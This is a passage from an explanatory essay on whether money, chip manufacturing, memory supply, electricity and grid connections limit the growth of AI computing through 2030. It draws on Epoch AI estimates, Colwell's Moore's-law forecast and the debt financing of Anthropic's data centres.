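Even 13 per cent was much faster than the growth of the chip market, which averaged 5 per cent a year from 1996 to 2016. But the number of companies with a leading-edge fab fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016, so the average survivor's share of the market grew by about 14 per cent a year. Together with the growth of the market, that was enough to pay for the rising costs.

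Companies can't keep dropping out forever. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if the trends continued, sometime between 2026 and 2032 the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer, and building one fab for each new generation would take the industry's entire revenue. They didn't expect this to happen, since they thought chipmakers would have to slow down first.

So far the slowdown has been mild. Intel, Samsung and TSMC still make advanced chips, though TSMC plans to take about three years between its 2-nanometre process and its next full generation, instead of the previous two. Faster sales growth has helped. Chip revenue grew from $343 billion in 2016, by Thompson and Spanuth's figure, to $602 billion in 2022. That is about 10 per cent a year, twice the earlier rate.

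Expensive fabs don't necessarily make computing expensive, either. The cost of a fab has risen at most 14-fold since 1995, while the most complex chips have gone from about 64 million transistors to about 100 billion, so the factory cost per transistor has fallen steeply. Rising fab costs have mainly limited how many companies can afford to build them.

### Colwell's forecast

Robert Colwell told chip designers in a 2013 talk, *The Chip Design Game at the End of Moore's Law*, that when Moore's law ended, "it will be economics that stops it, not physics". Colwell had been Intel's chief chip architect from 1990 to 2001, according to Silicon Valley Watcher's *The Fiscal Limits Of Moore's Law* (2013), and was running DARPA's microelectronics office when he gave the talk.

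Colwell argued that chip companies like Intel spend billions on a new generation because they expect to earn back more. That worked while each generation was much better than the last. Clock speeds rose 3,500-fold between 1980 and 2010, and Colwell guessed that clever design had added another factor of 50. He expected much smaller gains from the remaining generations, and doubted that companies could keep selling new chips that were only 10 per cent better.

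Colwell also explained why the top chip of each generation doesn't pay for itself. The Register's *Silicon daddy* reports that Intel sold three million Pentium Pro processors at about $1,000 each over a year and a half, which was not very good business by Intel's standards. The real profits came later, when smaller, cheaper teams moved the design to the next manufacturing process, where each chip cost less to make, and Intel sold it in huge numbers. A company therefore designs a 7-nanometre chip partly for the money it will make from the 5-nanometre version. If it doubts that the 5-nanometre version will be profitable, it has less reason to design the 7-nanometre one.

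Companies that foresee the last generation of chips have less reason to build the one before it, so Moore's law could end earlier than one would expect from the costs of any single generation. One large company might bring this about by ceasing to invest. Colwell told CNET, in an article that Scientific American's *End of Moore's Law* republished, that if Intel stopped investing, the makers of chip-manufacturing tools would stop as well.

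For planning at the Defense Department, Colwell used 2020 as the end date for Moore's law and 7 nanometres as the last generation. He thought the industry would in practice push on to 5 nanometres even if it gained little, which would delay the end until at least 2022, and he expected it to come at about that time. He also rejected a view close to the idea that money is the only limit, namely that computer builders would find a way to keep Moore's law going as long as there was demand.

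The forecast was wrong about the date. Chips made with 5-nanometre processes were in commercial production by 2020, and TSMC has introduced two more generations since.

Demand from AI explains only part of the error. The AI building boom began in 2023, so sales of phones and other products must have paid for the earlier 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre generations. AI has contributed more to funding later generations. Colwell didn't foresee the boom, although he listed new applications among the ways that electronics could keep advancing.

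Colwell was also right that the gains from each generation would shrink and that the slowdown would bring back special-purpose chips. At least one company did drop out, as he described. The CNET article used a $6 billion GlobalFoundries plant in New York to show how expensive chipmaking had become, and GlobalFoundries later announced that it would not develop the next generation. Moore's law continued because GlobalFoundries' competitors kept going. When one company drops out, its customers go elsewhere, and the remaining companies can spread their costs over more chips. The industry would stop advancing this way only if the last company dropped out too.

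Claim (c), that economics will stop progress before physics does, is therefore still open. AI has postponed any test of it by an unknown number of years. The clearest evidence for (c) would be TSMC deciding not to build a generation of chips that its engineers knew how to make.

### Borrowing against future revenue

A company can buy chips with borrowed money instead of profits and repay the loan from what the chips earn, provided that lenders expect those earnings.

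Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how much lenders will lend, using the AI developer Anthropic as its example. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to spend $50 billion on computing infrastructure in the United States. Its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was below $9 billion. By August 2026 Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme. Investors had arranged much of it early in the year, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

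Investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy chips for Anthropic, which didn't borrow the money itself. The company buys more than a gigawatt's worth of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if the payments stop. The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it.

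The buildings have a similar arrangement. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and provide to Anthropic. Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Broadcom, which benefits when customers install more TPUs, did the same for most of the chip debt, which has three parts. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It must then cover any remaining losses of the lenders it supports, up to a reported $29 billion.

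| Part of the debt | Amount | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | before B | yes | 1 point above US government bonds |
| A2 | $24 billion | before B | yes | 5.75% |
| B | $4.5 billion | last | no | 8.5% |

The gap of 2.75 percentage points between the interest rates on A2 and B reflects both Broadcom's support for A2 and the A2 lenders' right to be repaid first. If being repaid first were worth one point, Broadcom's support would be worth only 1.75 points. The interest rates don't show how much each contributes, so Epoch AI treats 2.75 points as an upper bound on the value of the support. On the $24 billion of A2 debt, that is at most $660 million a year.

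The interest rates also don't show how much investors would have lent without Broadcom's support. Investors provided only 13 per cent of the chip money without it. They might have lent the rest at an interest rate a percentage point or two higher, or refused.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for the leading AI developers. The evidence for this is good for a company in Anthropic's position, and stock-market investors have since been just as willing to fund it. Anthropic's first public share sale, in November 2026, raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available.

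It is less clear that guarantees can grow with the industry. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment in this way by 2028, and the first deal covered a little over one. If Broadcom backed all of it on the same terms, its guarantees could approach $580 billion, and lenders would have to judge whether it could honor them. A guarantee also shifts the risk of default to Broadcom rather than removing it. Anthropic would be most likely to default in a slump in demand for AI, when Broadcom would also be selling fewer chips.

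Suppliers are also investing directly in their customers. Alongside the public sale, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately, and HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* lists AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC among the buyers. Nvidia bought $10 billion. Besides funding research, chip companies' profits now go into AI developers, who spend much of the money on chips. This lets compute grow faster while AI revenue is rising, but it also makes part of the demand for chips depend on the chip companies' own profits.

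### Signs of strain

The largest buyers of AI chips used to pay for them from the cash their businesses brought in. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70 per cent a year. Their operating cash flow, the cash they generate before any investment, was growing by about 23 per cent. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

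*Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports a Reuters analysis of the first nine months of the year. The five companies invested $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion in cash, the first time investment had exceeded cash generated in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, they had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

All five companies were profitable in June and becoming more so, partly because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is in use. But the companies have already cut share buybacks, their easiest source of extra money, by 83 per cent to $13.6 billion, so there is little left to cut. Further growth in spending now requires savings, borrowing or new shares. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter.

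If the trends continued, the five companies would need rapidly growing amounts of outside money. CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026), citing Binance Research, reports that they invested $230 billion in the third quarter and had cash flow of $199 billion, a gap of about $31 billion. If investment grew at 70 per cent a year and cash flow at 23 per cent, the quarterly gap would be about $146 billion after one year and $364 billion after two. Investors already seem more wary. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 per cent after its results and Meta's fell 7 per cent, as both raised their spending plans.

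Anthropic's explanation for its third-quarter operating loss is better evidence of scarce compute than of scarce money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice and at high prices. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that customers consistently want more than its available compute can provide. Some of the figures are also less bad than they look. The operating loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, and most of the $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge that arose because the company's convertible notes had become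 more valuable.

The larger worry is what Anthropic has promised to pay. In November 2026 it disclosed commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing. According to 吕 (2026), *Anthropic更新招股书*, a Chinese report on the filing, about $70 billion falls due in the 12 months from October 2026, and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. That leaves roughly $378 billion for the following 39 months, or $116 billion a year. In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its revenue on computing. To meet the payments without exceeding that share, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, around two and a half times its annualised revenue for October.

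That seems achievable for a company whose quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, but its quarter-on-quarter growth has already slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. Anthropic may also not have to spend the full amount, because about $214 billion of the commitments carry a right to cancel or depend on conditions, such as a partner raising its own finance. Those conditions can also hurt Anthropic, which warned that if finance became harder to get, some partners might deliver capacity late, deliver less of it or charge more.

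Some people in the industry say money is the main limit. *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article published by The Information, reports a discussion among executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. These companies borrow money, so they have an interest in persuading lenders to be more generous. Even so, the executives' claims were milder than the headline. Charles Fisher of Lambda complained that lenders assume chips wear out quickly and that only a few giant companies want them. But he also said the problem can be timing more than capital, because data centres take years to build and demand appears much faster. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said capital markets would always have money for projects with creditworthy customers.

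Robbins's remark fits the Anthropic deals. Money is plentiful for projects backed by a strong company and harder to get for the rest. Anthropic itself may be in the second group, since Blackstone expects rating agencies to rate it just below investment grade, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). Finance probably did not limit the largest developers in 2026, when chips and memory were scarce, but it could within a few years if spending keeps growing faster than cash flow.

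### How many more times can spending double?

Spending on computing can't outgrow the economy for ever, however willing lenders are. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in computing infrastructure (data-centre buildings, computers and networking equipment) at 1.4 per cent of the country's output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent before the boom.

If spending grows by a factor G each year and output grows by 5 per cent a year before inflation, the time it takes to reach a share of s per cent is

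years = ln(s / 1.4) / ln(G / 1.05)

| Share of US output | Doublings of the share | Years if spending doubles every year | Years if it grows 70% a year | Years if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 6.2 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 14.3 |

The United States spends about 3 per cent of its output on defence and about 18 per cent on all private investment, including houses. If spending on computing doubled every year, it would pass the defence budget in 2027 and today's total private investment in 2030. Before then, the money would have to come from most other kinds of investment or from lower consumption by Americans. At 70 per cent growth a year, the recent rate for the five large companies, the same thing would happen about a year later.

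The starting point is uncertain, but this has little effect on the dates. An earlier version of the estimate in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026) put the total at about 1.5 per cent, of which AI accounted for about 0.8. If only the AI part doubled every year, each date in that column would be less than a year later. Epoch AI counts as AI all computer purchases above the 2015 to 2022 trend, so the AI figure may include some ordinary office computers.

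AI might also leave more money to spend by making the economy grow faster. If output grew by 20 per cent a year instead of 5, spending that doubled every year would reach 10 per cent of output in 3.8 years instead of 3.1. The whole world's output is nearly four times America's, so drawing on all of it would allow about two more doublings. Exponential growth would soon use up even these larger sums, so the current pace can hardly last much beyond the early 2030s unless AI transforms the economy on a scale that no country has experienced.

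Financial analysts expect growth to stop much sooner. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows investment by the large cloud companies rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $777 billion in 2026. The consensus forecast is about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030. But analysts have been far too cautious lately. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). The flat forecast after 2027 may mostly reflect analysts' reluctance to predict several years of rapid growth.

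### If chip sales stopped growing

A plateau in spending on equipment might also slow the research that makes equipment better. Chip sales pay for research, and Bloom and colleagues found that chips kept improving at a steady percentage only because research effort kept growing. If AI companies stopped increasing their purchases, the argument goes, chip companies would stop increasing their research budgets, and hardware progress would almost stop. Buyers of compute would then lose two sources of growth, because their budgets would be flat and each dollar would buy hardly any more than before.

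In the model that Bloom and colleagues fitted, chip density would still be growing by about 15 per cent a year after ten years of frozen research budgets, down from 35 per cent. That is a serious slowdown, but density would still double about every five years, so "almost stop" is too strong.

One reply is that chip research takes so long that the boom's effects have hardly begun to appear. Chip companies are earning far more than they did in 2022, and if they put some of the extra money into research, the results will arrive in the 2030s. The same model gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose the boom doubles research effort and effort then stays at the new level. Density growth starts at 70 per cent a year and follows

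g(t) = 0.70 / (1 + 0.136t)

Growth would stay above the old 35 per cent for a little over seven years and would be about 30 per cent after ten. A boom could therefore sustain normal progress for most of a decade before the plateau slowed it. This probably makes the reply look stronger than it is, because the model leaves out the years that research takes and the waste that comes from expanding it quickly. The result also depends on chip companies spending their windfall on research, when they could pay it to shareholders or, like Nvidia, invest it in their customers.

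Other parts of the reply are weaker. Sales of phones and other products would still fund some research, as they did before 2023, but they would have to support fabs that chipmakers had built for a much larger market. Competition could lower the high profit margins on AI chips, which would make compute cheaper without any research. That gain would come only once, and compute would fall in price by less than chips because chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. If chips made up half of the cost and their price fell by three quarters, a dollar would buy 1.6 times as much compute, little more than one year's improvement in price-performance at the recent rate.

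A fall in chip sales would do more damage than a plateau. Chip companies would have to pay for new fabs out of shrinking revenue, and the next generation would look like a worse investment, which is the situation Colwell described.

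## Why does more spending not bring chips and electricity at once?

Chip buyers spent so much in 2026 that suppliers couldn't keep up, and much of the extra money went into higher prices instead of more hardware. The split between price and quantity depends on supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one per cent.

Suppose the quantity supplied is proportional to P^e, where P is the price and e is the elasticity of supply. Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to P^(1+e). Doubling spending therefore multiplies the price by 2^(1/(1+e)) and the quantity by 2^(e/(1+e)). The elasticities in this table are illustrative.

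| Elasticity | Extra quantity if spending doubles | Rise in price | Spending needed to double the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15% | 74% | 32 times as much |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 4 times as much |
| 4 | 74% | 15% | 2.4 times as much |

With a supply elasticity of 0.25, buyers who double their total spending from $100 billion to $200 billion get only 15 per cent more chips. Supply responds about this weakly over a few months because the factories are already full. Over ten years, the response is closer to the last row, because companies can build new factories and power stations when prices are high.

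Memory chips in 2026 were close to the first row or below it. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports that makers of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, had about five times as much revenue in the third quarter as a year before. They shipped only 14 per cent more bits, so the average price per bit was about 4.4 times as high, which gives an elasticity of about 0.09. The figure is rough, because makers tend to ship more bits each year whatever the price, and because part of the price rise came from a shift towards expensive drives for data centres.

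DRAM, the working memory of a computer, shows a similar pattern. Revenue rose 24.5 per cent in one quarter, to more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Shipments rose about 4 per cent, according to a different research firm's count in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Together, these figures suggest an elasticity of about 0.2. The price of one common DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

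### What takes so long

The supply of chips and electricity responds slowly to more spending because both have long lead times. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's 2024 study of AI training with its 2025 estimates of lead times.

| What a developer or its suppliers need | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| An order of tens of thousands of AI chips | about 6 months |
| New chip-making machines | 12–18 months |
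| A large expansion of an existing fab | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |
| A data centre | 1–2 years |
| A gas or solar plant (construction only) | under 2 years |
| A very large power plant | 2–3 years |
| A new transformer | up to 2 years |
| Connection of a new power plant to the US grid | about 5 years |
| A long-distance transmission line | about 10 years |

Some of this work can go on at the same time, but the project can't finish until its slowest part does. A developer with chips on order and a finished building has no extra compute until its transformer arrives.

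### From wafers to finished AI chips

To make an AI chip, TSMC prints processors on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. Memory makers stack DRAM dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in a single package, mostly with a process called CoWoS.

In 2025 processor dies were fairly easy to get, while packaging and HBM were scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM that year, but only about 12 per cent of the most advanced processor dies. An AI company could outbid phone makers for more dies. There was hardly anybody left to outbid for packaging and HBM, so making more AI chips required building more factories first.

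Packaging capacity grew quickly. Using the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later. This nearly fivefold increase was faster than the 60 per cent a year TSMC had planned. The supply of memory grew more slowly. Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chips in late 2025, and quotes a Micron executive who had not seen such a gap between demand and supply in 25 years in the industry.

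In 2026 the shortage spread to ordinary DRAM. Companies were running more AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, which need a lot of ordinary processors and memory as well as AI chips. IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元*, a Chinese market report, says the number of AI chips per ordinary processor has fallen from four to two. GamesBeat reports that HBM prices in the second quarter were lower than a year earlier, while ordinary DRAM prices surged. Both kinds of memory start as DRAM wafers, so a manufacturer with full factories can make more of one only by making less of the other.

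AI companies got more memory than the 4 per cent growth in memory shipments suggests, because they outbid other customers. TechRadar reports that shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20 per cent. AI companies can take no more memory from phone and PC makers than those makers were going to buy.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that the big cloud companies' capital spending would rise by 98 per cent in 2026 and by another 50 per cent in 2027. It put memory's share of the total at 47 per cent in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. If so, for every $100 these companies spent in 2026, $53 went on things other than memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, but only $48 of it would go on things other than memory. Their spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would therefore fall by about 9 per cent.

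Chip designers can respond to a memory shortage by using less memory in each chip. According to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, Nvidia is considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its future Rubin Ultra chip. Each chip would have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50 per cent more chips. Changes like this allow more chips to be made than the supply of a scarce part would suggest, but each chip is less capable.

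### Electricity and the queue for the grid

Electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that powering an H100 from a new gas plant, including the cost of building the plant, would add at most about 20 per cent to the chip's cost. It expected this to rise to 40 per cent by 2030, because computation per dollar was improving faster than computation per watt. It has since found that the two have improved at about the same rate, so the share may not rise much. AI companies can therefore afford to pay well above the usual price for power.

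Data centres have difficulty getting electricity quickly. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the most acutely binding constraint on American computing and judges energy sources by "speed-to-power", or how fast they can supply a data centre. Works in Progress argues that the bottleneck is connecting to the grid, not a shortage of energy. Before connecting a new power plant or data centre, grid operators must study how it would change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005, but the wait has since risen to 55 months.

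A developer can avoid part of the queue by generating power on its own site, with sources such as gas or solar panels with batteries. But a gas plant needs turbines, which only a few companies make in large sizes, and often a new pipeline. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, has named pipelines as a possible obstacle.

Permit delays and local opposition are harder to solve with money. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to matter less in the current political climate. When Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to hold it to the 300 megawatts it was already buying. They argued that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes grid capacity, permitting rules and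 political opposition as tightening constraints in the United States. Some places have adopted moratoria on new data centres, and opponents of these bans are challenging them in court as unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline listed by Faster, Please!

Money helps with some of this. A developer can apply for permits before it has raised the funds to build, pay for grid upgrades that would otherwise raise its neighbours' bills, or build somewhere more welcoming. Gulf states, for example, are offering energy and capital to attract data centres. But a developer can't simply buy a favourable vote from a local council, and starting again at another site takes time.

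The existing grid may also have much more room than the queues suggest. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so they usually have spare capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes a Duke University study which found that American grids could take on about 100 gigawatts (GW) of new data centres without new power plants or lines. Mother Jones (2025) reports that this depends on the data centres being willing to cut their power use at times. That looks worthwhile for an AI company, because a data centre that shut down for 1 per cent of the year would lose about 1 per cent of its computation, while one that waited a year for a connection would lose all of that year's. Utilities and regulators still have to agree to such terms, and a study of grid capacity doesn't show how quickly they will.

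### Could training runs keep growing until 2030?

Epoch AI's 2024 study combined the limits on power and chips in one forecast to examine whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-4.

For each limit, Epoch AI estimated the supply in 2030, the share one developer could use for a single training run, and the computation this would allow over two to nine months. Its power calculation started with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, calculating with shorter numbers to double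 efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would divide the power needed by 24, leaving 27 × 5,000/24 megawatts, or about 6 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's estimate of the power supply starts with the roughly 40 GW that all American data centres could draw in 2024. Growth of 15 per cent a year would bring this to about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. A developer that had a third of the AI capacity and used 80 per cent of its share for one training run would have about 8 GW for that run.

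Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by between 30 and 100 per cent a year, in line with growth in packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Its middle estimate was that one training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100), enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC raised its capital spending by 15 per cent a year and its wafer capacity by 8 per cent a year. Epoch AI inferred from this that raising capital spending by 50 per cent a year would increase capacity by only about 27 per cent a year.

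| Limit | What one run could use in 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power from sites across the United States | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit and chips the second, ahead of training data and delays within the computation. The study forecast what suppliers could support and only briefly discussed whether anyone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for such a run.

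The power estimate has turned out to be too low. Epoch AI had deliberately assumed that utilities would build no faster than the utilities themselves and independent analysts predicted. But Epoch AI found that AI data centres worldwide had already reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025. The United States has received about 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which suggests an American total of about 22 GW. The country had therefore come most of the way to the study's middle estimate for 2030 within about a year and a half.

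Chips have also kept up so far. The 2024 study estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and that one developer could get that many only if the world had about 100 million. Epoch AI counted about 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025. If that total grows 2.3-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, it will pass 100 million in early 2028.

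As of mid-2026, the largest known training run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Unless a developer has done a larger run without disclosing it, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take a 400-fold increase, or about 4.5-fold a year from now. That is within the historical range of four to six times a year, but it leaves no room for a slow year.

*AI in 2030*, published in 2025, also expected growth to continue, with the largest runs needing about 10 GW by the end of the decade, but it allowed that runs beyond a few gigawatts might prove logistically impossible by then. It also gave a reason to expect the growth of training runs to slow even if chip production doesn't. In 2025 a leading run used about 2.5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year and capacity 2.3-fold, that share nearly doubles every year and reaches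 20 per cent in about three years. After that, a developer with a fifth of the world's capacity could enlarge its runs only as fast as capacity grew, unless it took a bigger share from its rivals or trained for longer.

Epoch AI's forecast seems sound on what is feasible but weaker on which limit comes first. According to CNAS, power was the tighter limit at first, but chips became the tighter one in 2026. The order could change again before 2030, because memory makers and utilities are both expanding.

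### A limit, or a lull between chip generations?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. That year was unusual because companies had just seen from ChatGPT what AI could do, and Nvidia's H100 was new. The market was also much smaller, so suppliers could multiply AI chip output by diverting a small part of their capacity.

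Part of the 2.5-fold growth comes from better chips. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year, so the number of chips has grown by about 56 per cent a year. That is near the middle of the range Epoch AI forecast in 2024.

Growth in spending would predict about the same total. The five largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 per cent a year, and AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year. These figures would match whether budgets or supply set the pace, since companies can't spend money on chips that nobody has made. Prices are better evidence of which one does, and in 2026 the prices of memory and of rented H100s both rose.

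There are hints that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests that it may be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had only recently begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, and had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Shipments of Google's chips also fit this explanation. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Part of the increase came from a move to a more powerful chip, but Broadcom also shipped about 65 per cent more chips. One quarter is weak evidence, but the industry could hardly have increased shipments this much if it were at a hard limit.

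Counting FLOP also misses some of the progress. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity, because newer systems also have better memory and faster connections between chips.

The largest single sites have grown faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power capacity every ten. These rates equal 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year. Their ratio is about 1.4, which matches the yearly improvement in chips' energy efficiency.

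The next record may take longer. Colossus 2 reached about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. According to the plans Epoch AI had found by June, no site would beat it until October 2027, when a Google site called Goodnight should reach 2 million. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should follow with 3.7 million in January 2028. If the seven-month trend continued, the record would be about 5 million by then. The longer gap could mean that sites of this size are running into limits on power and construction, that some builders have not yet announced their plans, or that developers now prefer several large sites. Three other sites were due to reach about a million H100-equivalents in October and November 2026.

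The figures through late 2026 fit a temporary lull in growth at least as well as a supply limit. The memory shortage could still slow growth, because much of its effect would come in 2027, when cloud companies expect to buy Rubin chips in large numbers. If new capacity grows much less than 2.5-fold in a year when Rubin is on sale and budgets are still rising, a supply limit will be the better explanation.

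### Will high prices end the shortages?

Many economists would expect these shortages to end on their own, because high prices make new factories profitable, companies build them, and the extra supply brings prices down. Memory makers certainly have an incentive to build. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that the three big memory makers will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating profit from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. It also forecasts that their spare cash from DRAM in 2026 alone will exceed the total for the previous ten years by about 65 per cent.

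Spending can expand supply over time. TSMC's chip-packaging capacity, for example, grew nearly fivefold in two years. Power plants have also been built quickly before, with the United States adding about 25 GW of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010, more than all its AI data centres used in 2025.

Data centres have also been built faster than forecasters expected. xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days, which is an extreme case, but Epoch AI (2025) found that even gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less. In its 2025 article on lead times, Epoch AI expected Hyperion, then planned at more than 1.5 GW, in late 2029 or 2030. A year later, it had found plans for the site to have its 3.7 million H100-equivalents about two years earlier than that.

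Colossus was built quickly, but other projects may not be able to match its speed. xAI used an empty factory in Memphis instead of constructing a building, and it ran gas turbines on the site while it waited for more power from the grid. Few places have both a suitable building and neighbours who will tolerate the turbines. Colossus also began with only about 100,000 H100-equivalents. xAI's Colossus 2 took about 16 months from its first entry in Epoch AI's records to reach eleven times as many.

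The two sites happen to fit Epoch AI's rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI used the rule to estimate when a developer might own a trillion dollars' worth of compute. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth in 2025. At its growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, or around 2035 if lead times lengthen. The later date assumes that investors wait to see what one round of building earns before they pay for the next. The lenders behind Anthropic's data centres committed much of their money before its revenue rose sharply, so the delay could be shorter.

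Building faster doesn't help when suppliers can't deliver the parts. OpenAI's Stargate project is a $500 billion plan for more than 9 GW of capacity by 2029, but in April 2026 it had 0.3 GW in operation, with six more American sites under construction.

Memory will probably take longest to recover. The main new memory factories will not begin production until 2028, according to IT之家. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) forecasts that quarterly rises in DRAM prices will slow from 5–10 per cent at the start of 2027 to 0–5 per cent at the end. Together, the year's rises would leave prices 8–31 per cent higher at the end of 2027 than at the start, with no return to 2025 levels.

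Even when the factories open, demand may have grown enough to use all of their output. But a factory takes years to build and can open just as demand falls. The memory industry has been through several such slumps, which is one reason memory makers invested cautiously in 2023 and 2024. More large customers are signing long-term contracts, which lead makers to build factories they might not have built otherwise. However, a contract signed in 2026 mostly pays for memory that will arrive in 2028 or later.

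## Do more chips keep producing better AI?

Even if a developer gets every chip it ordered, twice the hardware may not do twice the useful work. Some steps in a calculation can't start until others finish, so extra chips sit idle. Twice the useful work doesn't make an AI model twice as good either, because each improvement takes more computation than the last.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

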